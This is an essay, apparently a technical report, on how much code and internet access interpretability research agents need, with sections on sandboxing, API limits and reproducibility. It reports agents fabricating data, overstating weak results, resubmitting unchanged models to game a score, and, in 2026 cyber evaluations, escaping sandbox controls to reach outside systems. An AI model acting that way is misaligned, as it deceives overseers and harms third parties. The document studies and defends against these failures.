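Goodfire now sells a platform called Silico, which also began as an internal tool. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an agent that "plans and runs experiments, returns results, and learns over time", but gives no success rates. According to the analyst firm Verdantix, individual researchers can download Silico for macOS, and companies can run a version on their own infrastructure.

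*Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, gives the price as $1,000 a month. That buys enough credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 each.

According to Balsam, Silico adds four things to a general coding agent: infrastructure for training and studying models with a trillion parameters, instructions in which Goodfire's researchers wrote down their research judgement, an interface for tracing where each result came from, and the ability to keep a long investigation coherent. Only the infrastructure extends what the agent can run, so Goodfire seems to have found that a capable agent with open code execution still needs a good deal of guidance.

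As with Scribe, the published uses of Silico are selected successes, with no count of failed attempts. In one, a user edited a model's weights to rescue a reinforcement-learning run that had collapsed into always producing the same first token. In a one-day hackathon, Goodfire's staff removed half the parameters from some models, reportedly without loss of performance.

### A question that the fixed API cannot express

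Custom code and internet access often come together, but they help with different parts of an investigation. Suppose an agent already knows that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small promotes the recipient's name and is now testing whether the head represents "Mary" with the same activation pattern when the name comes first in the sentence as when it comes second.

An agent can't answer this with the four functions in Haklay and colleagues' system, because they don't return the activations themselves and can't patch in an average over many sentences.

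An agent writing custom code could start by generating test sentences. With 20 names, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose a recipient and a giver. Using both name orders and ten sentence templates gives 7,600 sentences, half with the recipient first. For each sentence, the agent would save z, the 64 numbers that head 9.9 computes at the final "to" before W_O maps them into the residual stream.

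It then trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the recipient's name from z:

p(name) = softmax(Wz + b).

The agent trains the probe only on sentences where the recipient comes first and tests it on sentences where the recipient comes second. Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. High accuracy would mean that the pattern for each name is much the same in both positions.

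The agent also needs an intervention to check whether GPT-2 uses this pattern. In the illustrative cells below, `first` holds the recipient-first sentences, `recipient` lists the recipient in each, and `second` holds sentences where the recipient, Mary, comes second. The code assumes the sentences in each set are equally long.

```python
# Cell 2: average the head's output for each name
site = "blocks.9.attn.hook_z"
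_, saved = model.run_with_cache(first)
z = saved[site][:, -1, 9]
mean = {n: z[recipient == n].mean(0) for n in names}

# Cell 3: replace the pattern for Mary with the one for Anna
def swap(z, hook):
    z[:, -1, 9] += mean["Anna"] - mean["Mary"]
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(second, fwd_hooks=[(site, swap)])
```

If GPT-2 uses the same pattern in both positions, the logit of "Anna" should rise relative to that of "Mary". Adding a random vector of the same length should have much less effect. The agent could also make the swap in heads 9.6 and 10.0, using each head's own averages, in case they act as backups.

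This investigation needs custom code for a new metric (accuracy across positions), a trained probe and a new intervention. It doesn't need internet access if GPT-2 and the usual Python packages are already installed, though access would be useful for some possible follow-up questions.

| What the agent does next | Does it need custom code? | What would it need from the internet? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the swap in three heads at once | Yes | Nothing |
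| Repeats the test on ordinary text | Yes | A text collection |
| Looks for a similar head in Pythia-160M | Yes | The model's weights |
| Tries a specialised analysis method | Yes | A software package |
| Compares its answer with the original human analysis | No | The paper |

A researcher could download all of these in advance and put them in an isolated environment. Goodfire did much the same for the Evo 2 task by supplying the loading code, the sparse autoencoder and the genome. Live access helps most when the agent's results determine what it needs next. For example, the agent might look for a text collection with many three-person sentences only after the head behaves oddly on a few of them.

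### Three failures and the critics

Software developers can run tests to check whether their code is correct. Goodfire points out that research has no equivalent, so an agent has to decide for itself when an experiment is finished and whether to believe the result. Goodfire describes three ways in which its agents tended to be too optimistic.

When a bug or a blocked download stopped an experiment, some agents substituted synthetic data and drew a figure with the trend they expected to see. Cutting off the network could make this more common, because a missing dataset is one of the triggers. Designers of isolated environments should supply the data the agent is likely to need and give it a clear way to report that an experiment couldn't run.

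Agents also reported weak results too favourably. Goodfire's examples include an agent that emphasised the one input in a hundred that showed an effect, and another that called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision P, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall R, the share of true cases found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Whether a score of 0.5 is weak depends on how common positive examples are. If half the examples are positive, a classifier that always answers "yes" scores 0.67. But rRNA genes take up less than 1 per cent of the *E. coli* genome, so always answering "yes" would score below 0.02, and a feature that scored 0.5 would be informative. If an agent reports the score without this baseline, readers can't tell whether it is weak.

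Finally, agents mistook bugs for discoveries, accepting results such as 100 per cent accuracy without suspicion. The name probe could easily produce such a result. A linear probe that reads 64 numbers can usually fit any labels on 40 sentences, so an agent that trained the probe on 40 sentences and mistakenly tested it on the same ones would see perfect accuracy even if the head carried no information about names. The agent could detect the error by shuffling the names and training again, because the accuracy would still be perfect.

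Goodfire's main remedy is a critic agent, a second language model that looks for problems in the first one's work. Goodfire has used one critic to review finished experiments, another to watch the session and intervene when it detects the agent taking a shortcut, and a third with which researchers can discuss an experiment while it is still running. In one example, GPT-5 read a transcript of Claude Sonnet 4's work and found a mistake in the experiment's code.

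How much a critic can catch depends on what it reads. Invented data should be visible in the code, even if the written report doesn't mention it. To catch selective reporting, the critic also needs the results the agent left out. Some bugs only show up in a new control experiment, such as the one with shuffled names, so a critic that can only read may miss them. Goodfire gives no figures for how many errors its critics catch or how often they raise false alarms.

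### Good engineering, rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of what happens when an agent has almost unlimited access and plenty of criticism. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, no longer resembles the data the model was built for. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

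Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had full use of a Linux machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of API credit and further credit for GPUs. It originally had five days, and Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth. It could also delegate work to subagents and submit drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They needed human help mainly with a bug in the agent software and a rewrite to make the prose readable. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6.

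The TabPFN case is close to interpretability because the agent was looking for a useful signal inside a model. The agent was free to invent any metric, but it considered only six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With days left, it committed to a paper arguing that no such signal gives an advantage. The reviewer called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Automated reviewers did not solve the problem. The agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, such as hand-picked examples, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. It is also unclear how well the stricter reviewers could tell good papers from bad, since a reviewer that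 rejected everything would have been right about these two.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of the kind Goodfire describes. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Both main agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The models may have become more honest since Goodfire's report, or the instruction to double-check subagents may have helped. The remaining errors were of judgement, with agents too quick to abandon promising ideas after small tests.

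More resources would probably not have fixed either paper, since both agents finished with over half of their API credit unspent. A repeat of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, and Kirgis and colleagues judged that it had many of the same faults. GPT-5.6 Sol did find a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mainly on artificial changes to its data.

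These are only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. But they were well placed to judge whether an agent had made progress, and neither found the decision close.

### What changes when there is a score

Agents do much better when they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents train small language models to behave better. Each team worked on one of ten problems, such as sycophancy or deception, and a separate program scored every trained model on several benchmarks.

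The two studies gave their agents similar access to code and the web, but very different tasks.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open research question | Reduce one measured problem |
| Code | Full use of a Linux machine | Any training program that a monitor approves |
| Internet | Open web | Web search and paper retrieval |
| Limits | Six days, $3,000 of API credit, plus GPU credit | Up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU per method |
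| Who or what judged the work | The original authors | Benchmarks, including one that the agents never saw |

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The overall score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents had a reason to improve all of them. In a test with only one benchmark, the best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measure the same problem, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on the other.

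On all ten problems, the leading method also beat the original model on the benchmark the agents had not seen. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best method with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' method won every time. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or revise it, while each agent team's result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

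Agents could also cheat on the score. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent), and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

The paper's first version had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title is more accurate because the results cover problems that already have good benchmarks. Explanations of a model's internals can only sometimes be scored this way. HyVE's circuits come with known answers, but an agent studying an unfamiliar feature in Evo 2 has no known answer to check against, so its situation is closer to that of the agents whose papers were rejected.

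Neither study tests interpretability APIs. Both gave their agents open-ended coding tools, and neither included a group restricted to prepared experiments. But Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy task with tighter restrictions on the agents, which gives a rough idea of how much custom methods and internet access each helped on that task. The table shows the best result from the first 150 methods in each run.

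| Condition | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 23.3% |
| No internet, but a literature review prepared in advance | 29.4% |
| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |
| No sharing of results between agents | 17.1% |
| Only supervised fine-tuning, on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Only supervised fine-tuning, on any data the agents could build | 2.9% |

Agents without internet access did no worse as long as they had the literature review. Removing the internet meant removing web search and paper retrieval, so the result provides little evidence about the value of downloading packages or model weights. The result for each condition also comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of one condition differ by more than the gaps they found when removing the internet, the review or the sharing of results.

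Restricting the training method seems to have lowered results much more. The agents limited to supervised fine-tuning could still write programs and, in one condition, build whatever training data they liked, but they could not change the training objective. When Chen and colleagues let them add one term, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a frozen copy, the best result over the full run rose from 4.5 to 18.7 per cent, compared with 26.4 per cent for the unrestricted agents.

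Much of the remaining difference seems to come from steering, which 74 per cent of the unrestricted methods used. The winning method steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then trained the original to match the copy's outputs. An agent with separate prepared functions for steering and fine-tuning could not have built this method unless the designer had also provided a way to use steering within fine-tuning.

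## What each design contains and where containment fails

Code that can build a new training method can also overwrite the model under study, open unrelated files, or run up a large bill. The safeguards against this depend on where the designer has put the limits.

The executor, the program that carries out the agent's requests, can limit what the agent does. If it offers four functions, a request for a fifth fails. A sandbox works from outside the running code, using the operating system or a virtual machine to restrict what any program can reach. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses sandboxes in its evaluations of AI models. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that a model's tool calls run inside the sandbox, which limits the model's access to outside systems. An instruction in the agent's prompt is the weakest kind of limit, because it works only if the agent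 follows it.

### Seven channels at five levels of access

The table shows what enforces the limit on each channel, assuming a careful designer who sandboxes any code the agent writes.

| Channel | Results computed in advance | Structured tool calls | Programs over a tool library | Custom Python in an isolated environment | Open code execution with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Nothing to limit | Executor: no function takes a path | Sandbox | Sandbox | Sandbox around the machine, instruction inside it |
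| Processes | Nothing to limit | Executor: only its own functions run | Sandbox | Sandbox | Sandbox around the machine, instruction inside it |
| Network | Nothing to limit | Executor: no function takes an address | Sandbox | Sandbox | Instruction |
| Credentials | Nothing to limit | Executor: keys stay in its own process | Sandbox: keys stay outside | Sandbox: keys stay outside | Instruction, for any key on the machine |
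| Target model's weights | Nothing to limit | Executor: functions can't save changes | Executor if the model runs in a separate process, otherwise instruction | Sandbox for the saved copy, instruction for the copy in memory | Instruction, unless the saved copy is read-only |
| Computing budget | Fixed by the script | Executor, if it sets maximums | Executor for experiments, sandbox for the program's own running time | Sandbox | Sandbox for the machine, spending caps for outside services |
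| Text returned to people | Instruction | Instruction | Instruction | Instruction | Instruction |

The sandbox assumption matters most for programs over a tool library. MAIA's paper describes only a Python interpreter. If there is no sandbox, every entry in that column that depends on one becomes an instruction to the agent rather than an enforced limit.

The weights are harder to protect once an agent can write its own interventions. Khan and colleagues let HyVE's programs work on the loaded target model, and a program that can replace a head's output can also change the head's weights by mistake. Giving each program a fresh copy of the model would stop the mistake from affecting later experiments. This is easy with HyVE's two-layer transformers, but a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would require loading 140 GB every time. A faster precaution is to run a few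 fixed sentences through the model before and after each program and check that the outputs haven't changed.

HyVE's caps on attempts and hypotheses limit the number of programs, but a single program could still loop for hours or fill the machine's memory. The sandbox therefore has to limit time and memory as well.

An agent without network access can still see whatever is inside its sandbox. In one test with very little outside access, AISI found that an agent could identify the organisation, the operator's full name and part of the cloud infrastructure. A sandbox should therefore contain nothing that its designer would mind seeing in the agent's report, because the report leaves the sandbox even when the network is closed.

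The executor can limit the length of the report each run returns, but it can't ensure that the report is true. A length limit is most useful when the target model is unreleased and its developer wants to keep the weights secret. If an agent could disguise weights as ordinary text and each run could return 100 kilobytes, copying out 140 GB of weights would take 1.4 million runs. The same limit would be useless for GPT-2, whose weights anyone can download.

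Open code execution can still have a strong sandbox. The agent might have full control of a rented virtual machine but no access to the researcher's own files. This sandbox protects the researcher from the agent, but it doesn't protect outside websites. Limits on individual tools are also easy to get wrong. Goodfire warns that a notebook tool can fall outside the permission rules that govern an agent's shell. Limiting the whole machine is safer because the limit then applies to every tool.

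### When a fixed API limits what an agent can do

The entries for structured tool calls depend on how the designer wrote the functions. A short list of functions limits the agent's actions only if each function is narrow and the agent can't reach the target model except through the executor.

Every argument should have a type, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and the executor should reject values of any other type. No argument should accept code, an arbitrary file path or an arbitrary network address. A function that loads one of five named datasets is safe in this respect, but one that loads a dataset from any web address gives the agent a network connection.

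This condition rules out some useful flexibility. The agent couldn't supply its own measure as code, as TransformerLens allows. The designer would have to offer a choice of named measures instead, such as a difference between logits.

The executor also needs resource limits for each call and for the whole investigation. With only a per-call limit, the agent could still use any amount of resources by making more calls.

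A person has to review the code behind each API function. The arguments restrict what the agent can ask for, but the function runs with whatever access the executor has. A patching function could write temporary files to a shared folder or leave an intervention attached to the model, and neither would be visible in the arguments.

### A review of `run_patching`

Haklay and colleagues published the definition of their patching function, `run_patching`, as the agent sees it. It restricts the function's arguments but sets no resource limits.

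| Condition | What the definition contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typed arguments | Text for sentences and tokens, whole numbers for positions, layers, heads and the number of results | Met, if the executor checks the types |
| No code, paths or addresses | No such argument | Met |
| Resource limits | No maximum for any list or for the number of results | Not met |
| Reviewed implementation | Documentation, with the function's body left out | Needs a separate review of the code |

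Python doesn't enforce the types in a function's definition, so the external system that executes the agent's calls has to check them. The agent writes these calls as lines of Python. The definition limits the agent if the executor picks out the function's name and checks each argument. But if the executor runs the line as ordinary Python, an argument could contain any expression, and the agent would effectively have an interpreter. The executor can't treat a request as plain data, because the agent may write `prompts[0]` to mean the first example sentence. A safe executor would look up `prompts` and a few other names, and reject the rest.

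Without these limits, an agent could make very large requests. A single call with 1,000 sentence pairs and all 144 heads in GPT-2 small would need 144,000 patched runs. An agent could also ask for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and a call with one sentence pair and 144 heads would then return about 7.2 million numbers. The backbone has to write out any new sentences, which discourages huge requests, but it can refer to the supplied examples in a few characters and repeat them.

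Suppose the designer allowed at most 40 pairs, 12 components and 10 reported tokens per call, and 30 calls per investigation. One call could then start at most

40 × 12 = 480 patched runs

and return 4,800 numbers, and one investigation could start at most 14,400 patched runs. This would be enough for the earlier study of 144 heads on 20 pairs, which would take 12 calls. It is also about twice the 14.2 calls that the published agent averaged per component. The limits would mainly catch mistakes, such as an agent that repeats the same request after an error.

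The review should also cover the code that loads the model. Haklay and colleagues' loader sets `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets it run Python code that comes with a downloaded model. GPT-2 doesn't need this, so a reviewer would probably turn it off. With a model from an unknown publisher, the loader could run code that neither the agent nor the designer wrote, with all of the executor's permissions.

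The published class also includes the function that creates the loader. This function accepts the name of a model to fetch, which is close to accepting an address. The agent is instructed to assume the model is already loaded, but that is a weak limit here too. The executor should accept calls to the four experiment functions and nothing else in the class.

None of this suggests that the agent did anything wrong. Haklay and colleagues built the system to study how to evaluate explanations, and there is little to protect in a research prototype running on GPT-2. A designer would need to fix the limits and the loader before reusing the same definition for an unreleased model.

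### Misleading reports and harmful findings

An agent confined to perfectly reviewed functions can still report misleading conclusions. It might run 14 experiments and mention only the two that support its hypothesis. It might also misname an experiment, as Haklay and colleagues' agent did when it reported the effect of ablating head 9.9 although it had no ablation function.

Some misleading claims come from a poor understanding of the method. Tan describes an agent working on a task like the one with Mary and John. It presented a check as validation, but its code only looked up whether a component was in the list it had received. In other cases, agents claimed causal validation when their checks were not causal.

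Structured calls make some of these claims easier to catch. If the report gives a patching result but the executor's log contains no patching call, the claim is false. A person or another model still has to judge whether a real patching result supports the conclusion, which is harder.

Goodfire says human verification is already the main bottleneck in scaling up agents' experiments. It also argues that a backlog of unreviewed experiments does less damage than a backlog of unreviewed software, because researchers can work on related questions in the meantime. That is true only while nobody relies on the unreviewed results. HyVE relies on them immediately, since its prompt for each component includes the roles it has already confirmed for other components. An error in the first component could affect every later explanation before anyone has seen it.

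Accurate findings can also cause problems. If an experiment identifies the direction in a model's activations that makes it refuse dangerous requests, the finding helps anyone who wants to remove the refusals. A designer could keep the direction inside the executor and return only a label for it, so that the agent can steer the model without reading the numbers. But if the model is public, a description of the method and the layer may be enough for someone else to find the direction. The remaining protection is to restrict who may read the results, which has to be decided separately from which functions the API offers.

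### Intended isolation that failed in 2026

Three organisations reported in 2026 that agents had acted on systems outside their assigned tests. All three cases were cybersecurity evaluations, in which the agents were assigned to attack a test system. None involved interpretability research, but they are still useful evidence of how intended limits can fail.

In July, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the weak point was an internal service that models could reach to install software packages. Agents meant to work separately also used it to exchange messages.

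Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection on.

AISI had enabled internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and says the investigation found no evidence of resulting harm.

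The three failures involved different kinds of limit. OpenAI's sandbox had an opening for a practical purpose. Anthropic's limit on network access was only a statement in the prompt. AISI's sandbox protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, but very little restricted what agents did on the internet.

These cases don't show how often an interpretability agent would do something similar, because the developers had relaxed their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the models' tasks included looking for ways into systems. An agent explaining attention heads has less reason to look for a way out, although it might have some if the answer to its task is online. The setup mistakes are more relevant, because an interpretability lab could just as easily leave a package service reachable or misconfigure a connection.

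Anthropic's figures also show why a record without incidents is weak evidence of containment. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the incidents were spread evenly, a lab that reviewed 1,000 runs would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding none. This is only a rough guide, because four of the six runs affected the same organisation. A lab learns more by running a program inside the environment that tries to make an outside connection and confirming that it fails. Anthropic says careful validation of all internet access paths before the evaluations began could have helped reveal its problem sooner.

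OpenAI says it is now creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and controlling access to model weights more closely. AISI now requires justification for giving agents internet access and argues that containment should not depend on a model complying with its boundaries. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced an update on its security changes and the work that remains.

For interpretability, AISI's rule would mean starting without a connection and asking what the research would lose.

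### Loading everything beforehand

The loss may often be small. Tan calls mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents, partly because most experiments run entirely on a computer and need only a model and some computing power. The researcher can load the model, the data and the analysis packages before the agent starts. HyVE works on a model already in memory, and the agents in SAEScientist-Bench had no internet access.

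The agent's backbone model also brings a good deal of knowledge. Goodfire gives the example of Evo 2, a DNA model that seems to behave differently when it reads the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine learning specialist might see nothing special in them, but an agent readily recognises them without a search engine as the three stop codons, which mark where a cell should stop building a protein.

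Installing every package in advance would also have removed the reason for the opening in OpenAI's sandbox, because the environment would then have needed no package service.

Storage is rarely the difficult part. GPT-2 small takes up about half a gigabyte. The Pile, a text collection, is about 800 GB, but Haklay and colleagues needed only 150 examples from it to check the supposed previous-token head. A designer could load a sample large enough for most questions.

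It is harder to predict what the agent will need. Suppose there are 20 models, datasets and packages that might prove useful, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being needed in a given investigation. None of them looks worth preparing on its own. But if the designer leaves them all out, the chance that the agent will need at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

The designer could prepare all 20, but would have to find compatible versions, check the licences and test that everything loads. This work is worthwhile if many agents will use the same environment, but for a single afternoon's investigation it could easily take longer than the research.

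A missing resource can also make the results worse, not just delay them. Goodfire's agents sometimes invented data when they couldn't download the real dataset. Even an honest agent may run a weaker test, such as using sentences from its own templates instead of ordinary text, and the report might not make clear that a better test was available.

This loss is hard to measure because there is no record of the experiments an agent never tried. Chen and colleagues' agents did no worse offline in the one run where they had a prepared literature review. But their task came with benchmarks and a clear goal, so the designers knew roughly what the agents would need. An offline agent couldn't have searched for the real dataset that GPT-5.6 Sol found in the TabPFN task.

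A request system would make a wrong guess matter less. The agent would name the model or dataset it needs. A person or a separate program would check the request, download the files, and give the agent a read-only copy. Only the request would leave the sandbox, and it should have a fixed format and a short maximum length.

The wait matters more for shorter projects. A two-hour delay is just over 1 per cent of the six days that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, but it is at least twice as long as a typical Seer experiment. For short experiments, it would be better to approve common models and datasets in advance, so that a program can supply them immediately.

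Another reason to make the copies read-only is to prevent agents from leaving notes in them for one another. Goodfire sometimes gives the same open-ended question to several agents and treats agreement between them as a form of replication. That agreement would be much weaker evidence if one agent had left notes in a shared folder and the others had read them.

There is a strong case for loading everything beforehand when the questions are about a known circuit in a public model, because the designer can list most of what the agent will need and the agent loses little by being offline. The case is weaker for open-ended questions, where following up a surprising result may require data that nobody thought to provide. Even then, the need for a missing dataset is a reason to supply it, but is not enough to justify full internet access.

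## Which results can be rerun and checked

Read-only copies of models and data also make an experiment easier for others to repeat. Repeating an agent's work can show whether the same experiment returns the same number, whether a new run of the agent reaches the same conclusion, and whether that conclusion is true.

### One patching result, three questions

In the illustrative patching call on head 9.9, the probability of "Mary" fell by 0.14. Anyone with the same copy of GPT-2, the same pair of sentences and the same function can repeat the call and get the same result, because the function reads GPT-2's probabilities without sampling any words. The last few decimal places may differ on another graphics processor.

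Two runs of the agent could produce that number but lead to different conclusions. In one run, the agent might check only the probabilities of "Mary" and "John", find no sign of a transferred name, and conclude that the head carries structural information. In another, it might also check "Anna", find that the name's probability has tripled from 0.0001 to 0.0003, and conclude that the head copies names.

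Agreement between runs wouldn't show that the conclusion is correct either. If ten runs all left out "Anna", they might all lead to the conclusion of structural information, which would be wrong in this example. Instead of repeating the same call, the researcher would need a different experiment, such as one that measures changes in logits.

Repeating an experiment exactly can also hide how much its result depends on the choice of sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that automatic methods find a different circuit when given new examples from the same source, or the same task in different words. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that a discovery method estimates each component's importance from a sample of inputs, then applies a rule, such as a threshold, to decide which components to keep,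 so small differences in the estimates can change the circuit.

Suppose the threshold is an average effect of 0.020, and a head's true average is 0.022 with a standard deviation of 0.04 across sentences. With 20 sentences, the standard error is 0.04 / √20, or about 0.009, so the head would fall below the threshold in about 41 per cent of samples. A researcher who always reruns the same 20 sentences would get the same answer every time and miss this variation between samples.

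Some of the variation reflects real differences between circuits. Wu and colleagues find that different wordings tend to activate different circuits, so a task may have no single circuit. Haklay and colleagues' agent starts from a published circuit and cannot determine how much that circuit depended on the sentences used to find it.

### What a sufficient record contains

Rerunning an experiment requires a complete record of what the agent ran.

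| Part of the record | Structured calls | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Function names and arguments, in order | The code of every cell, in the order the cells ran |
| Software | Version of the tools | Version of every package |
| Target model | Version of the weights and the loading settings | The same, plus any changes that the code made |
| Chance | Random seed | Every seed that the code or its packages use |
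| Leftovers | Nothing, if each call starts fresh | Variables and interventions from earlier cells |
| Data | Any dataset that a function reads | Copies of everything the agent downloaded |

The log for structured calls can be short because the designer has already fixed most of the software, but it still has to be complete. For example, Haklay and colleagues' agent can write `prompts[0]` instead of a sentence, so the log has to include the sentence that `prompts[0]` stood for.

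Loading settings are easy to forget. TransformerLens can change a model's weights as it loads them, in ways that alter the internal activations but not the predictions. Haklay and colleagues' loader turns off three of these changes. If their log recorded only "gpt2-small", someone who loaded the model with the default settings could get different activations.

Repeating the agent's whole investigation would also require the same version of the backbone model and the full prompt. Even then, the agent might run different experiments. The provider may also eventually withdraw that version of the model.

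Agents can easily record their abandoned ideas, which human researchers usually leave out of a paper. *MechEvalAgent* argues for keeping these records because they show whether the agent changed its hypotheses in response to evidence. They also show how many experiments the agent ran before the one it reported.

### A notebook that gives two answers

Suppose an agent measures the average effect of patching head 9.9 on 20 pairs of sentences. In the illustrative notebook below, `patch` returns the change in the probability of the correct name.

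```python
# Cell 1
pairs = load_pairs()    # 20 pairs of sentences

# Cell 2
effects = [patch(pair, (9, 9)) for pair in pairs]
print(sum(effects) / len(effects))

# Cell 3
pairs = [p for p in pairs if clean_probability(p) > 0.5]
```

The agent runs the three cells in order, and cell 2 prints −0.09. Cell 3 then drops eight pairs on which GPT-2 was not confident of the right name to begin with. The agent reruns cell 2, which now prints −0.14 because only 12 pairs are left. The new output replaces the old one, and the agent reports an average effect of −0.14 on 20 pairs.

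Another researcher opens the notebook, restarts it and runs every cell from the top. Cell 2 comes before cell 3, so it measures all 20 pairs and prints −0.09. If the eight dropped pairs had an average effect of −0.015, both numbers are correct:

(12 × −0.14 + 8 × −0.015) / 20 = −0.09.

The mistake is in the agent's description of the sample. The saved notebook contains one small clue, the cell numbers. Jupyter, the usual notebook software, numbers each cell by when it last ran, so the cells here would be numbered 1, 4, 3. A log of structured calls would have shown the mistake more clearly, because the last patching call would have listed 12 pairs.

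An agent can catch this kind of error by restarting the notebook and running it from the top before it reports anything. This takes as long as the experiments, plus the time to load the model. Rerunning doesn't protect against data that has changed since the agent downloaded it. A hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, would reveal the change, but only a saved copy would let someone repeat the original experiment.

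### The same agent, run again

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent repeatedly and got 15 groupings for each circuit. The groupings for the acronym circuit averaged −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.17, on the score that measures whether a grouping puts interchangeable heads together. The best one scored 0.30, above the human researchers' 0.16. Someone who ran the agent only once could have reported that it beat the experts or that it found nothing.

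Haklay and colleagues suggest using this score to pick the most coherent grouping from several runs, since it requires no human answer. On four of the five circuits they scored this way, groupings with higher scores tended to match the human groupings better, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. On Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.03. Picking the best of 15 groupings will also raise the score by chance, so a researcher who does this should report how many there were.

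Run-to-run variation also depends on how hard the question is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied small language models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. GPT-5.1 read ten of a model's decisions, with scores for how much each fact about the car had contributed, and wrote down the rule. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict 90 more decisions. Wang, Bau and Wallace ran this procedure five times on each of two models.

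One model output yes for any car from 2010 or earlier, and the agent found this rule in every run. The other model's rule combined fuel economy, interior and horsepower.

| Run | Facts in the rule that GPT-5.1 proposed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interior, price | 0.76 |
| 2 | Interior, price, fuel economy | 0.87 |
| 3 | Interior, condition, type of drive | 0.47 |
| 4 | Fuel economy | 0.57 |
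| 5 | Interior, price | 0.77 |

Three of the five runs included price, which is not in the rule, and none included horsepower, which is, so a majority vote would have given a wrong answer. The researchers discard the highest and lowest scores and average the rest, which gives 0.70 here. This average is a sensible way to compare tools, but it can't be used to determine which rule is correct.

GPT-5.1 chose no experiments in this study, so the variation came from how it interpreted the evidence. An agent that also chooses its own experiments has more ways to vary. In financial research, agents' answers vary between runs even when the answer is only yes or no. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), two runs on identical data disagreed 12, 15 and 20 per cent of the time for the three best backbone models. With a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed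 on only 15 per cent of the samples with a weak real effect.

### What MechEvalAgent checks

*The Story is Not the Science* introduces MechEvalAgent, a team of AI evaluators built on Claude Code and Scribe. The team receives a plan, the code and data, a guide to the code, and the final write-up, and works through a three-part checklist.

| Part | What MechEvalAgent does |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Checks that the code follows the plan and that the recorded results support the conclusions |
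| Reproducibility | Runs the code, then has a new session repeat the work from the plan and code, without seeing the written account |
| Generalisability | Tries the finding on another model and on new data, and tries any new method on a similar task |

MechEvalAgent's reproducibility check requires the new result to be within 5 per cent of the original and the conclusion to match. The checklist lists these separately, so MechEvalAgent can detect a changed number even when the conclusion stays the same.

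Its developers tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research and published the results in February 2026. In ten of the pieces, an agent had repeated published work. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a language model represents sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories that human researchers had published with their papers.

Over 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence item. The reproducibility checklist also covers duplicated code and code blocks that crash, so a project could fail an item even if its findings were repeatable. The research agents often fixed a crash in the next block. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and an item counted as failed if any one of those evaluations failed it.

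The lack of error bars is more worrying. None of the 20 agent-generated projects properly reported the uncertainty of its main results, while 60 per cent of the human repositories did. Results can change a lot with a new sample or run, so a reader can't interpret a small effect without this information.

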